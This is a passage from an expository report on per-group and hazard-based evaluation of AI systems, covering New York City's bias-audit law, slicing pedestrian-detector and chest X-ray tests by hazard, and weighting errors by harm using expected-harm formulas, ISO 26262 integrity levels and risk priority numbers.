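American medical regulation is at an earlier stage, because the FDA's guidance on how AI-enabled devices perform in different groups of patients is not yet final. The agency published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which includes an example model card, in January 2025 with the label "Draft – Not for Implementation". Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described it as a draft in May 2026. The FDA has put it on the B-list, the lower-priority of its two lists of planned guidance. Unlike the FDA's 1998 rule on drug trials, the guidance will not be binding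 even when final, and manufacturers may depart from its recommendations.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers since July 2023, so it offers evidence about what happens when a law requires per-group reporting. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check the tool every year and must publish a summary of the results.

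NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For each group, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward, and then the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and separately for "intersectional categories of sex, ethnicity, and race". US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

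A selection rate measures how often the tool selects people from each group, whether or not they suit the job, so it is not an error rate. A tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample. The equivalent for a car would be reporting how often it brakes by day and by night without recording whether anyone was in the road. Safety reporting can borrow the law's breakdown by intersecting groups, but it needs a different metric.

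The rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants. These are five of its fourteen intersectional groups:

| Group | Applicants | Share of data | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White men | 412 | 16.0% | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 8.8% | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American men | 24 | 0.9% | 45.8% | 0.878 |
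| Native American women | 17 | 0.7% | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The example also contains a mistake. Its table by race gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50%, but the intersectional table gives 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. The rate for the whole group has to lie between those two. The intersectional figures add up to 172 selected out of 395, or 43.5%, which would make the impact ratio 0.84 instead of the published 0.97. The numbers are illustrative, but the city published them to show auditors what a correct audit looks like. Checking the two tables against each other would have caught the mistake.

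### The option to leave out small groups

The city added the 2% option to the final rule after comments from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups. An auditor "may exclude a category that represents less than 2% of the data" when calculating impact ratios. The published summary must still give the number of applicants in the group, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for leaving out the ratio.

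In the worked example, three intersectional groups fall below 2%, including Native American women, who have the only impact ratio below 0.8. An auditor who used the option could truthfully report that every ratio in the audit was above 0.8.

Leaving that ratio out is defensible because it depends on 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. Publishing the ratio without a warning could mislead readers as much as omitting it.

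But that defence depends on the number of people in the group, and the rule uses their share of the data, so it can remove reliable figures and keep very unreliable ones. If 100,000 people apply, a group of 1,900 falls below the 2% cut-off, although its selection rate would have a standard error of only about one percentage point. In the rule's second worked example, which has 168 applicants, four Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include them. Their selection rate of 75% ties for the highest, which is the rate the auditor compares all the others with.

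For safety, the exemption would be worse, because dangerous conditions are often rare, both in use and in test data. Suppose 150 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set are lying in the road at night, and the detector misses 60 of them. This slice is 1.5% of the data and adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate, so a developer with a 2% exemption could leave it out of the comparison. But a safety report should reveal that the detector misses 40% of the people in this slice. The rule's duty to publish the count and rate for every group, however small, is the part worth copying.

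### Missing audits and missing applicants

The best evidence on how the law works in practice comes from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits and by November 2024 had found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although one industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often has automated features.

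The other companies did not necessarily break the law. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other conclusions. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company ignored the law or decided that it did not apply. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

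In 53% of the audits that employers published, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from a breakdown by sex alone, so they would have been missed if the law had not also required reporting by race and by intersections. However, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that Local Law 144 does not require employers to take any specific action, whatever the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

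Auditors often used the 2% option for Pacific Islander and Native American applicants, according to Gerchick and colleagues. A bigger gap came from applicants whose race or sex the employer did not know. In 83% of the audits, the calculations left out at least some of these applicants, and in several they far outnumbered the applicants whose details were known.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest possible selection rates for each group. If x applicants have unknown details, and all of them might belong to the group, then

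selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

They then divided these limits by the highest selection rate to get limits for the impact ratio. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

That assumption is extreme, as they acknowledge. The city's first worked example has 250 applicants with unknown details. If all of them were White women, the impact ratio for White women could be as low as 0.59 instead of the published 0.981. A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. About two of the 250 would then be Native American women, and that group's ratio could be from 0.71 to 0.91. Under this assumption, the share of ratios in the real audits that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%, still enough to make a clean result doubtful.

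Auditors cannot easily fill this gap. The city forbids them to infer applicants' race or sex, and auditors told another research team, Groves and colleagues, that they struggled to get the data they needed. Safety evaluators should find some of their data easier to collect, because a camera can record the time of day without anyone having to disclose personal information.

If an employer has too little data from real use, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no requirements for that data. Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, and others used data that produced the same selection rate for every group, so their tables had every row filled in but showed nothing about how the tool treats applicants.

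Enforcement did little to correct these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible.

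According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller blamed the weak reviews on the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A regulator of safety reports would need at least that much access, because random test scores and real ones can look the same in a published table.

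## Defining slices by hazard instead of by protected attribute

New York's bias audit law specifies which groups an employer must report on. An engineer testing a pedestrian detector has no such list, so they have to work out which conditions could get someone hurt and then define each one so that a tester can find it in the data.

### Where the list of groups comes from

Fairness evaluators take their groups mostly from discrimination law and histories of disadvantage. Barocas and colleagues observe that many well-known evaluations cover a few salient groups, often already disadvantaged, because a further disparity may compound an existing injustice. That reason applies whether or not anyone expects the system to fail on the group. It also applies to very different systems, so an evaluator might compare men and women on a hiring tool, a speech recogniser and a face classifier.

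A safety engineer starts from the operating domain and asks what could cause harm there. Carmakers call this hazard analysis and risk assessment. The answers depend on the system, since low sun can blind a camera but barely affects radar. They also depend on which hazards the analyst can imagine. If an auditor forgot to report results by sex, someone would soon point it out, but a forgotten hazard may go unnoticed until someone is injured.

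In practice, researchers often choose groups for neither reason. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) compared pedestrian detectors by gender, age and skin tone because fairness researchers study these attributes most and labellers can recognise them in street photographs. It also compared results by brightness, contrast and rain, which are common choices in research on testing self-driving cars. It left out fog and snow because the photographs contained too little of either. A hazard list would still include fog, marked as untested.

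### Labels for people and labels for conditions

Barocas and colleagues distinguish social constructs, such as race and gender, from observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. An evaluator who needs to know someone's race can consult official documents, but these may record a category that the person rejects. Asking the person is better but often impossible with existing photographs. Guessing from appearance can be wrong, and it can stigmatise people by implying that all members of a group look alike. Some people would also rather not be in the test set, because records of group membership can be used to harm them.

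Observable properties such as skin tone avoid some of these problems. But a result for skin tone doesn't establish much about race, which is usually what matters for discrimination.

Skin-tone scales show how hard it is to separate a hazard from a protected attribute. The Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru used to classify parliamentarians, began as four types for predicting skin cancer risk in lighter-skinned people, and two types for darker skin were added later. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues found in 2021 that Fitzpatrick types correlate more closely with self-reported race than with objective skin measurements. An evaluator who chose skin type to avoid labelling race may therefore have partly labelled race anyway.

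Ellis Monk worked with Google on a newer scale that has ten tones and covers dark skin in more detail. He chose ten because people are less likely to pick the same tone each time when a scale has more than ten or twelve. Google warns users not to equate the tones with races.

Defining a slice by a condition, such as darkness, removes several of these difficulties but not all of them. Calling a street dark imposes no identity on anyone, and a light meter can measure the light falling on the street in lux, the standard unit.

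One difficulty in defining slices by hazard is where to put the threshold. Barocas and colleagues ask how short hair must be to count as "short", and "night" raises the same question. In one of the datasets that Li and colleagues used, "day time" included dawn and dusk. To slice by image contrast, they divided the range between the lowest and highest values in their photographs, 11.42 and 89.45, into three equal bands. These boundaries were not based on the contrast at which detection becomes dangerously unreliable. Adding a single photograph with a higher value would move both boundaries and could put some of the other photographs in a different slice.

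Labellers also disagree about conditions. Li and colleagues measured agreement between their two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.813 for rain, 0.800 to 0.870 for gender and 0.828 to 0.925 for age, so rain was no easier to label than gender. Neither the annotators nor an arbitrator could tell the weather in 1,856 of the 5,933 photographs (31%).

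Using software to apply the labels can be worse if the software is the model under test. A detector that estimates how much of each pedestrian is hidden produces estimates only for the pedestrians it detects. The slice "more than half hidden" therefore contains nobody it missed, and the miss rate is zero however bad the detector is. LFW has a similar flaw because it includes only faces that a face detector found.

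### From a hazard to a test slice

An invented example, a car with automatic braking on a street lined with parked vans, shows how an engineer can get from a hazard to a slice:

1. Harmful event: the car hits a pedestrian who steps out from between two vans.
2. Contributing condition: a van hides part of the pedestrian's body, so the detector recognises a person too late or not at all.
3. Measurable definition: at the last moment when braking would still prevent the collision, a van covers 30% to 80% of the pedestrian's outline as seen from the camera.
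4. Labelling rule: two people independently outline the visible part and estimate the full outline. A third person decides if their results differ by more than ten percentage points. Cases that nobody can settle go into an "unknown" category, and the report gives their number.
5. Test data: the engineer finds or stages enough scenes that fit the definition, with different people, clothes and streets, and keeps them out of the training data.

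The third step requires the most judgement. Without the reference to braking, the slice would include many frames in which the car still has plenty of time to react. The 80% limit excludes people the camera can barely see. They are still in danger, but the remedy may be to drive more slowly past parked vans, and we cannot evaluate that by testing the detector.

Existing test sets may not contain the slice. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, because annotators could judge their age and gender with confidence. That is reasonable for a demographic comparison, but it excludes the pedestrians behind the vans. Even if a test set included them, a tester would need a way to find them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises compilers to mark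 the relevant subsets in a test set and make available the information that identifies them, advice that would also suit street photographs.

Staging a scene is often the only way to get data on a rare hazard. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring system for automated vehicles in a car park. When an actor lay in the path of a Volkswagen ID.3, the system flagged the unfamiliar posture and triggered an emergency stop. The researchers then retrained the car's perception model on the recording, and the retrained model recognised the person lying down. This is a sensible way to collect training data, but the second run is weak evidence of performance on the slice "pedestrian lying in the road", because the model had already trained on the staged scene.

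### Counting only the people the car could hit

Some pedestrians, such as those on the far side of a park, are in no danger from the car. A relevance filter removes them from the calculation, so the detector's score doesn't fall when it misses them or rise when it detects them.

Aslam and colleagues use a filter of this kind while the car is driving. Their "Safe Zone" is an area around the vehicle they calculate from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. The car runs several perception models, some using cameras and others using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A monitor compares only the objects the models detect inside the zone. Without the filter, harmless mismatches between detections of distant objects would set off frequent alarms.

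In the car park, Aslam and colleagues put a poster of a car on a box. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle. The monitor raised an alarm when the poster entered the Safe Zone, and the car stopped. The researchers describe the evaluation as qualitative and did not use the zone to calculate miss rates.

A tester could do so, however. If a car takes t seconds to react, travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration a, then

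stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 21 metres at 50 km/h and 7 metres at 25 km/h. A pedestrian standing in the lane 15 metres ahead would therefore count only at the higher speed. This filter can greatly change the miss rate. If 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set are inside the zone, and the detector misses 10 of them and 10 of the other 900, its miss rate is 2% overall but 10% for the pedestrians the car could hit.

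The filter has to use the pedestrians' labelled positions, because the detector gives no position for someone it misses, and it must allow for pedestrians moving. The car in the example needs about 2.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and a child running at 3 metres per second covers more than 7 metres in that time. The quantities that define the Safe Zone all describe the vehicle, so a tester would have to check that the zone's extra margin is wide enough to include a child on the pavement.

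The 50-pixel minimum that Li and colleagues used is a cruder filter, and it excludes children at shorter distances than adults. If a camera shows a 1.75-metre adult as 50 pixels high at 70 metres, a 1.1-metre child falls below the minimum beyond 44 metres.

### When the slice does not contain the person harmed

A fairness group usually contains the people whom the system's errors harm. When a product misclassified darker-skinned women, they were both the group reported in the table and the people with a reason to complain. Some hazard slices, such as pedestrians on unlit roads, also contain the people harmed.

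The slice "picture of a vehicle near the road", which includes the poster in the car park, contains no people who could tell the evaluator how a failure would affect them. If the car brakes hard for a poster, the likely victims are its passengers and whoever is driving behind, and the number of posters in the test set doesn't show how many people are at risk. The engineer therefore needs to write down who could be hurt and how, which is also necessary before weighting errors by severity.

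Defining slices by hazard also matters for repairs. A developer could reduce false braking by making the car ignore uncertain objects, which would make the driver behind safer but might put a pedestrian in front at greater risk.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

Some hazard slices are found only when someone reviews a model's errors. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a chest X-ray model that another researcher had trained on a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed examples of its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the collapsed-lung cases in the test set by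 whether a drain was visible.

About 80% of the collapsed lung cases had a chest drain. The model's area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the model reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time with a drain and 60% without. The overall area under the curve was 0.87, which was close to the published result for the original model and did not reveal the gap.

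These figures aren't exactly consistent. If both kinds of case had been compared with the same images of patients without the condition, the overall figure would be the average weighted by share, or about 0.91, so the comparison images presumably differed. The gap between the two slices is still large.

The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease. This is dangerous because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. A tester who started from the harmful event, a doctor missing an untreated collapsed lung, would have identified this slice before the model made any mistakes.

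Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets that can affect a model's performance. They also found it in hip fractures, where a model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. A large gap is not always a serious hazard, though. A model for X-rays of limbs did much worse on degenerative joint disease (0.76) than overall (0.91), but the researchers thought this unlikely to matter clinically because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

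They compared three ways to find such subsets. Experts can label subsets in advance, but only those they think of. Reviewing errors can reveal subsets that nobody expected, though a reviewer may overlook a rare one. An algorithm can also group images by the features the model computes from them, but a person then has to judge whether the groups mean anything, as with slices that a language model proposes. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in a high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error group. On the limb X-rays, the groups contained similar proportions of the subsets that the researchers were looking for.

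*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a reason grouping can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so its features may not record the differences in image quality that cause some errors. Clinical records often omit these differences too.

The drain also helps to explain a disparity between men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a model's performance at detecting collapsed lungs in another X-ray collection differed significantly by sex (p < 0.001), and that the proportion of patients with drains also differed. When the researchers balanced the data by the presence of drains, the disparity was no longer significant (p > 0.1). Drains probably caused much of the disparity, though this result doesn't establish that it vanished. A developer who had seen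 only the results by sex might have collected more X-rays of the group with worse results without addressing the cause.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this confusion by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels. It also warns that the labels in the collection Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used came from written radiology reports, and that some positive labels are on images taken after treatment. If some of those lungs had already recovered, the model could be marked correct for reporting a collapse when it had only recognised the drain.

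### Children, skin tone and darkness in pedestrian detection

Age is a protected attribute in many laws, but a child near a road is also a hazard that any engineer would list. Li and colleagues tested eight detectors from the research literature, using 8,311 photographs taken from vehicles in Europe and the United States. A pedestrian counted as detected if the box that the detector drew overlapped the labelled box by more than 50%. These are the miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors:

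| Group | All photographs | Day | Night |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |

The detectors missed children more often than adults by 20 percentage points, while the average difference by skin tone was 0.44 points and not statistically significant. That average is small partly because the detectors' disparities cancel out. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, while three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, though not significantly. As with face recognition, a manufacturer would need to test its own detector.

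Darkness affected miss rates far more than skin tone did. Miss rates were 17 to 20 points higher at night for both skin tone groups, and detectors with almost no overall disparity by skin tone still missed nearly half of the people in these groups after dark. The skin tone labels all came from a single American dataset.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children take up less of the picture. That is plausible, but they show only that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. Comparing children with adults whose boxes are the same size would test this better. If size explains the whole disparity, "small in the picture" would be a useful hazard slice that also includes distant adults. A safety case would still need the result for children, because they are at risk whatever the cause.

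The results also rest on only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults. To check whether this imbalance affected the disparity, Li and colleagues randomly removed up to 80% of the adults, and the disparity hardly changed. This is expected, since a random sample of the adults should have about the same miss rate as all of them. The check doesn't show whether the 591 children are typical.

The people without gender labels may be the most worrying group. Adults had a higher miss rate than either men or women, which is possible only because about 4,000 pedestrians had an age label but no gender label. If everyone with a gender label also had an age label, the miss rate for those 4,000, calculated from the published figures, was about 38%. When annotators cannot tell a pedestrian's gender, a detector probably has trouble recognising the pedestrian too, and a comparison of men and women leaves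 these people out.

### Reflective clothing at night

Reflective clothing makes people easier for human drivers to see, so an engineer relying on ordinary experience would probably not list it as a hazard. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, tested reflective clothing after finding that automatic braking did little to protect pedestrians in the dark.

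Braking systems that detect pedestrians reduce the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*. RevZilla's *Reflective gear may confuse emergency braking driver aids* reports that the odds of such a crash were 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower under artificial light, but no different at night without lighting. Nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness.

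IIHS had already made darkness a separate slice. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes tests of eight small SUVs in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low beams. IIHS also began rating cars on how well they braked for pedestrians at night. But the dummies in its standard test always wore black shirts and blue trousers (Carrier Management, 2025). In that test, the Honda CR-V earned an "advanced" rating and the Subaru Forester earned the top rating, "superior".

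For its January 2025 study, IIHS tested 2023 models of those two cars and the Mazda CX-5. Each car travelled at 25 mph (40 km/h) as an adult-sized dummy crossed its path at a right angle. IIHS ran the tests with no road lighting, at 10 lux and at the federally recommended 20 lux. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) lists the dummy's four outfits as black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket, and reflective strips arranged like those on a road worker's clothes.

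In *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025), the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed down for the dummy with reflective strips, whatever the lighting. The CR-V also hit the dummy in the reflective jacket every time. The CX-5 did better with black clothing, cutting its speed by 68% with high beams, but by only 30% with low beams and no road lighting.

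So the CR-V had done well on the slice "pedestrian at night" and still failed completely on part of it. Dressing the dummy in the same clothes every time made the standard test repeatable, but it also hid the failure. Road workers are among the people most likely to stand in the road at night wearing reflective strips, but no list of protected attributes includes them.

The study used only three cars and one dummy, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The strips were also on black clothing, whereas real safety gear is usually orange or yellow. But a later test by AAA, the American motoring association, supports the finding. AASHTO Journal reports that the cars AAA tested avoided 60% of night-time collisions with pedestrians in 2025, up from none in 2019. When AAA used the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete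 loss of detection.

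## Weighting errors by the harm they can cause

After defining a set of hazard slices, an engineer still has to decide how much a failure in each one matters. Missing an adult crossing in daylight and missing a child who steps out from behind a parked car each count as one miss, but the child is much more likely to be hit.

### What fairness metrics count

Fairness evaluators consider harm mainly when they decide which error rate matters most. For example, if a hospital uses software to pick patients for extra care, evaluators would look at false negatives, which leave sick people without that care. Barocas and colleagues cite one such system that gave different risk scores to Black and white patients in comparable health, which led to a large disparity in who was picked.

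Evaluators normally give equal weight to every error their chosen metric counts. Another evaluation that Barocas and colleagues cite found that five commercial speech recognisers had much higher word error rates for Black people than for white people. The word error rate counts each wrong or missing word once, so writing "a" instead of "the" counts as much as dropping "not" from "do not double the dose".

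Counting all errors equally works reasonably well for comparing groups of people. If serious errors make up a similar share of errors in each group, the group with the higher error rate also suffers more harm. That assumption is much less safe for hazard slices, because engineers often choose them for conditions that make a failure more dangerous.

### The expected-harm formula

Safety engineers can include those differences by calculating expected harm:

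expected harm = sum over all slices of (exposure × failure rate × harm per failure)

Exposure here is a slice's share of all cases in use. Harm per failure is an average that depends on how likely a failure is to injure someone and how bad the injury would be. Many pedestrians whom a detector misses are unharmed, because they stop at the kerb or the driver brakes. If harm per failure were 1 in every slice, the formula would give the overall failure rate in use.

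Here is an invented example with three slices. Adults by day make up 95% of the pedestrians a car meets, adults at night 4.9%, and children stepping out from behind parked cars 0.1%. The detector misses 0.2% of the adults by day, 2% of the adults at night and 20% of the children. The overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.049 × 2% + 0.001 × 20% = 0.31%

Suppose missing an adult at night does 5 times as much harm on average as missing one by day, and missing a child does 50 times as much. The last column uses a weight of 10 for children instead of 50.

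| Slice | Misses per million pedestrians | Share of misses | Share of expected harm (weights 1, 5, 50) | Share of expected harm (weights 1, 5, 10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adults by day | 1,900 | 61.7% | 11.3% | 21.6% |
| Adults at night | 980 | 31.8% | 29.2% | 55.7% |
| Children behind parked cars | 200 | 6.5% | 59.5% | 22.7% |

The children account for 6.5% of the misses. With a weight of 50, they account for about 60% of the expected harm, which would make them the obvious priority for the engineers. If the weight is 10 and the detector and road stay the same, their share is about 23%, and the engineers should probably start with adults at night.

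### What the total leaves out

Someone who publishes only the weighted total would report 16,800 units of harm per million pedestrians with the first set of weights and 8,800 with the second. Neither number means much to a reader who doesn't know the weights, because doubling every weight would double the total without putting anyone in more danger.

Comparing two totals can mislead even a reader who knows the weights. Suppose the developer releases an update that halves the miss rate for adults at night to 1% but doubles the miss rate for children to 40%. With weights of 1, 5 and 10, expected harm falls from 8,800 to 8,350, so the developer could truthfully announce a 5% improvement. With weights of 1, 5 and 50, expected harm rises 45%, from 16,800 to 24,350. The unweighted miss rate falls from 0.31% to 0.28%, so it would not reveal the worse result for children either.

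A developer who picks the weights after seeing the results can therefore pick the conclusion. Fixing them before the test prevents this, but the weights can still be wrong. Whoever sets the child's weight at 10 has decided that missing one child is as bad as missing two adults at night. People who would reject that trade if asked directly may not notice it when they see only the total.

### Integrity levels in car safety

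Carmakers have a standard way of combining severity and exposure without numerical harm weights. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, an analyst rates each hazard on three scales. A study for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reproduces the scales and applies them to a generic lane-keeping system.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive). Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where a failure would be dangerous, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or others involved could still avoid the harm. It can change the result a great deal. For example, an unintended swerve may get a lower rating if the brakes cause it than if the steering does, because the driver can still steer.

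The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. A higher level means stricter requirements, while "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. These are the levels for hazards with the highest severity, S3:

| Exposure | C1, simply controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
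| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

Each step down in severity lowers the level by one. The table therefore amounts to adding the three class numbers, with a sum of 10 giving D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A. Adding class numbers can replace multiplying the underlying quantities if each step on every scale multiplies the quantity by the same factor, such as ten. This assumption is hard to defend for severity, where one step separates an injury that people probably survive from one that may kill them.

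The classes are also wide. Under one method in the standard, a crash is S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing injuries in the top two grades of a medical injury scale, so a crash with an 11% chance and one with a 90% chance would both be S3.

A severe but rare hazard can get a low level. With severity S3 and exposure E1, even an uncontrollable hazard gets only an A. NHTSA's study stresses that the low level doesn't make such a hazard less severe. Suppose analysts gave both situations S3 and C3, but rated the one with adults by day E4 and the one with children behind parked cars E2. The situation with adults would get a D and the one with children a B.

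The standard guards against this by requiring analysts to give each hazard the highest level it gets in any driving situation. If "the car fails to brake for a pedestrian" gets a D on an ordinary daytime street, the whole hazard gets a D, including the part that involves children. Unlike a sum, taking the highest level doesn't let a good result in one slice make up for a bad one in another.

However, integrity levels can't replace measured results. The calculation doesn't include a failure rate, because analysts assign the level before anyone knows how often the finished system will fail. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, so a detector that misses a child in poor light while its electronics work correctly needs a separate analysis.

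Applying the scales to automated cars takes judgement too. NHTSA's study found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability for these cars. It assumed C3 for the most automated ones because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a method and worked results, but only for collision hazards from the systems that control a passenger car's motion.

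### Why multiplying ranks can put risks in the wrong order

Many engineers also use risk priority numbers, which look more like the expected-harm formula than integrity levels do. An analyst rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood, and how hard it is to detect in advance. Multiplying the three ratings gives a score from 1 to 1,000, and the team works on the highest-scoring failures first.

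The ranks are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, shows that when people multiply such ranks anyway, the 1,000 possible combinations produce only 120 different scores, and 15 combinations score 360. One of those 15 is a dangerous fault that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three and that the manufacturer has a moderately high chance of catching during design. Another is an equally common cosmetic fault that cannot be caught at that stage.

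The same small change can also affect scores very differently, as *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) points out. Raising the detection rank from 1 to 2 adds 100 to the score if severity and likelihood are both 10, but only 1 if they are both 1.

Ties are bad enough, but ranks can also reverse the true order. Suppose an analyst ranks the three pedestrian slices from 1 to 3 on exposure, miss rate and harm per miss:

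| Slice | Exposure rank | Miss rate rank | Harm rank | Product of ranks | Expected harm, child weight 50 | Expected harm, child weight 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adults by day | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Adults at night | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Children behind parked cars | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Harm ranks preserve the order of the weights but not their size. Missing a child is the most harmful failure whether its weight is 50 or 10, so its harm rank is 3 either way and children always come first. With a weight of 10, that order is wrong, because adults at night account for more than twice as much expected harm.

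Similar problems affect risk matrices, grids that rate each combination of likelihood and consequence. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, the risk analyst Cox warns that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. He adds that this pattern, which the pedestrian example shows, may be common in practice.

Instead of multiplying the ranks, Wheeler proposes sorting failures by severity first, then by likelihood, then by difficulty of detection. This keeps cosmetic faults from outranking dangerous ones, but it gives severity too much weight. With five ranks on each scale, a very unlikely failure of severity 5 would rank above a severity 4 failure that happens constantly. One reader of his column raised the same objection.

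*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues instead for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges and probability distributions in place of ranks. That seems better where data exist. A tester can measure a miss rate and count pedestrians on the road, so there is no reason to turn those figures into ranks. Harm per failure is harder to measure, but with a range such as "10 to 50", the engineers in the example could at least have seen that their priorities depended on its value.

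### Grading the errors of driving systems

Several recent evaluations have tried to measure harm from physical quantities. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, grade errors by how hard the car would have to work to avoid a collision. For a missed object, they calculate the braking that the car would need at each moment of the miss and record the highest value. If the object is standing still at distance R, this is the stopping-distance formula solved for the braking:

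required braking = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

Kaul and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. To stop before hitting a pedestrian standing 15 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h would need to brake at about 8.9 metres per second squared, close to the limit of 10 that they set for emergency braking. At 25 km/h it would need only about 1.9. An ordinary miss rate counts a failure to detect the pedestrian equally at both speeds.

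They grade false alarms differently, by the speed the car would lose if it braked for an object that isn't there. In one recording, a tracker reported a phantom object ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking needed at any moment was moderate, but over the whole period the car would have lost 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h.

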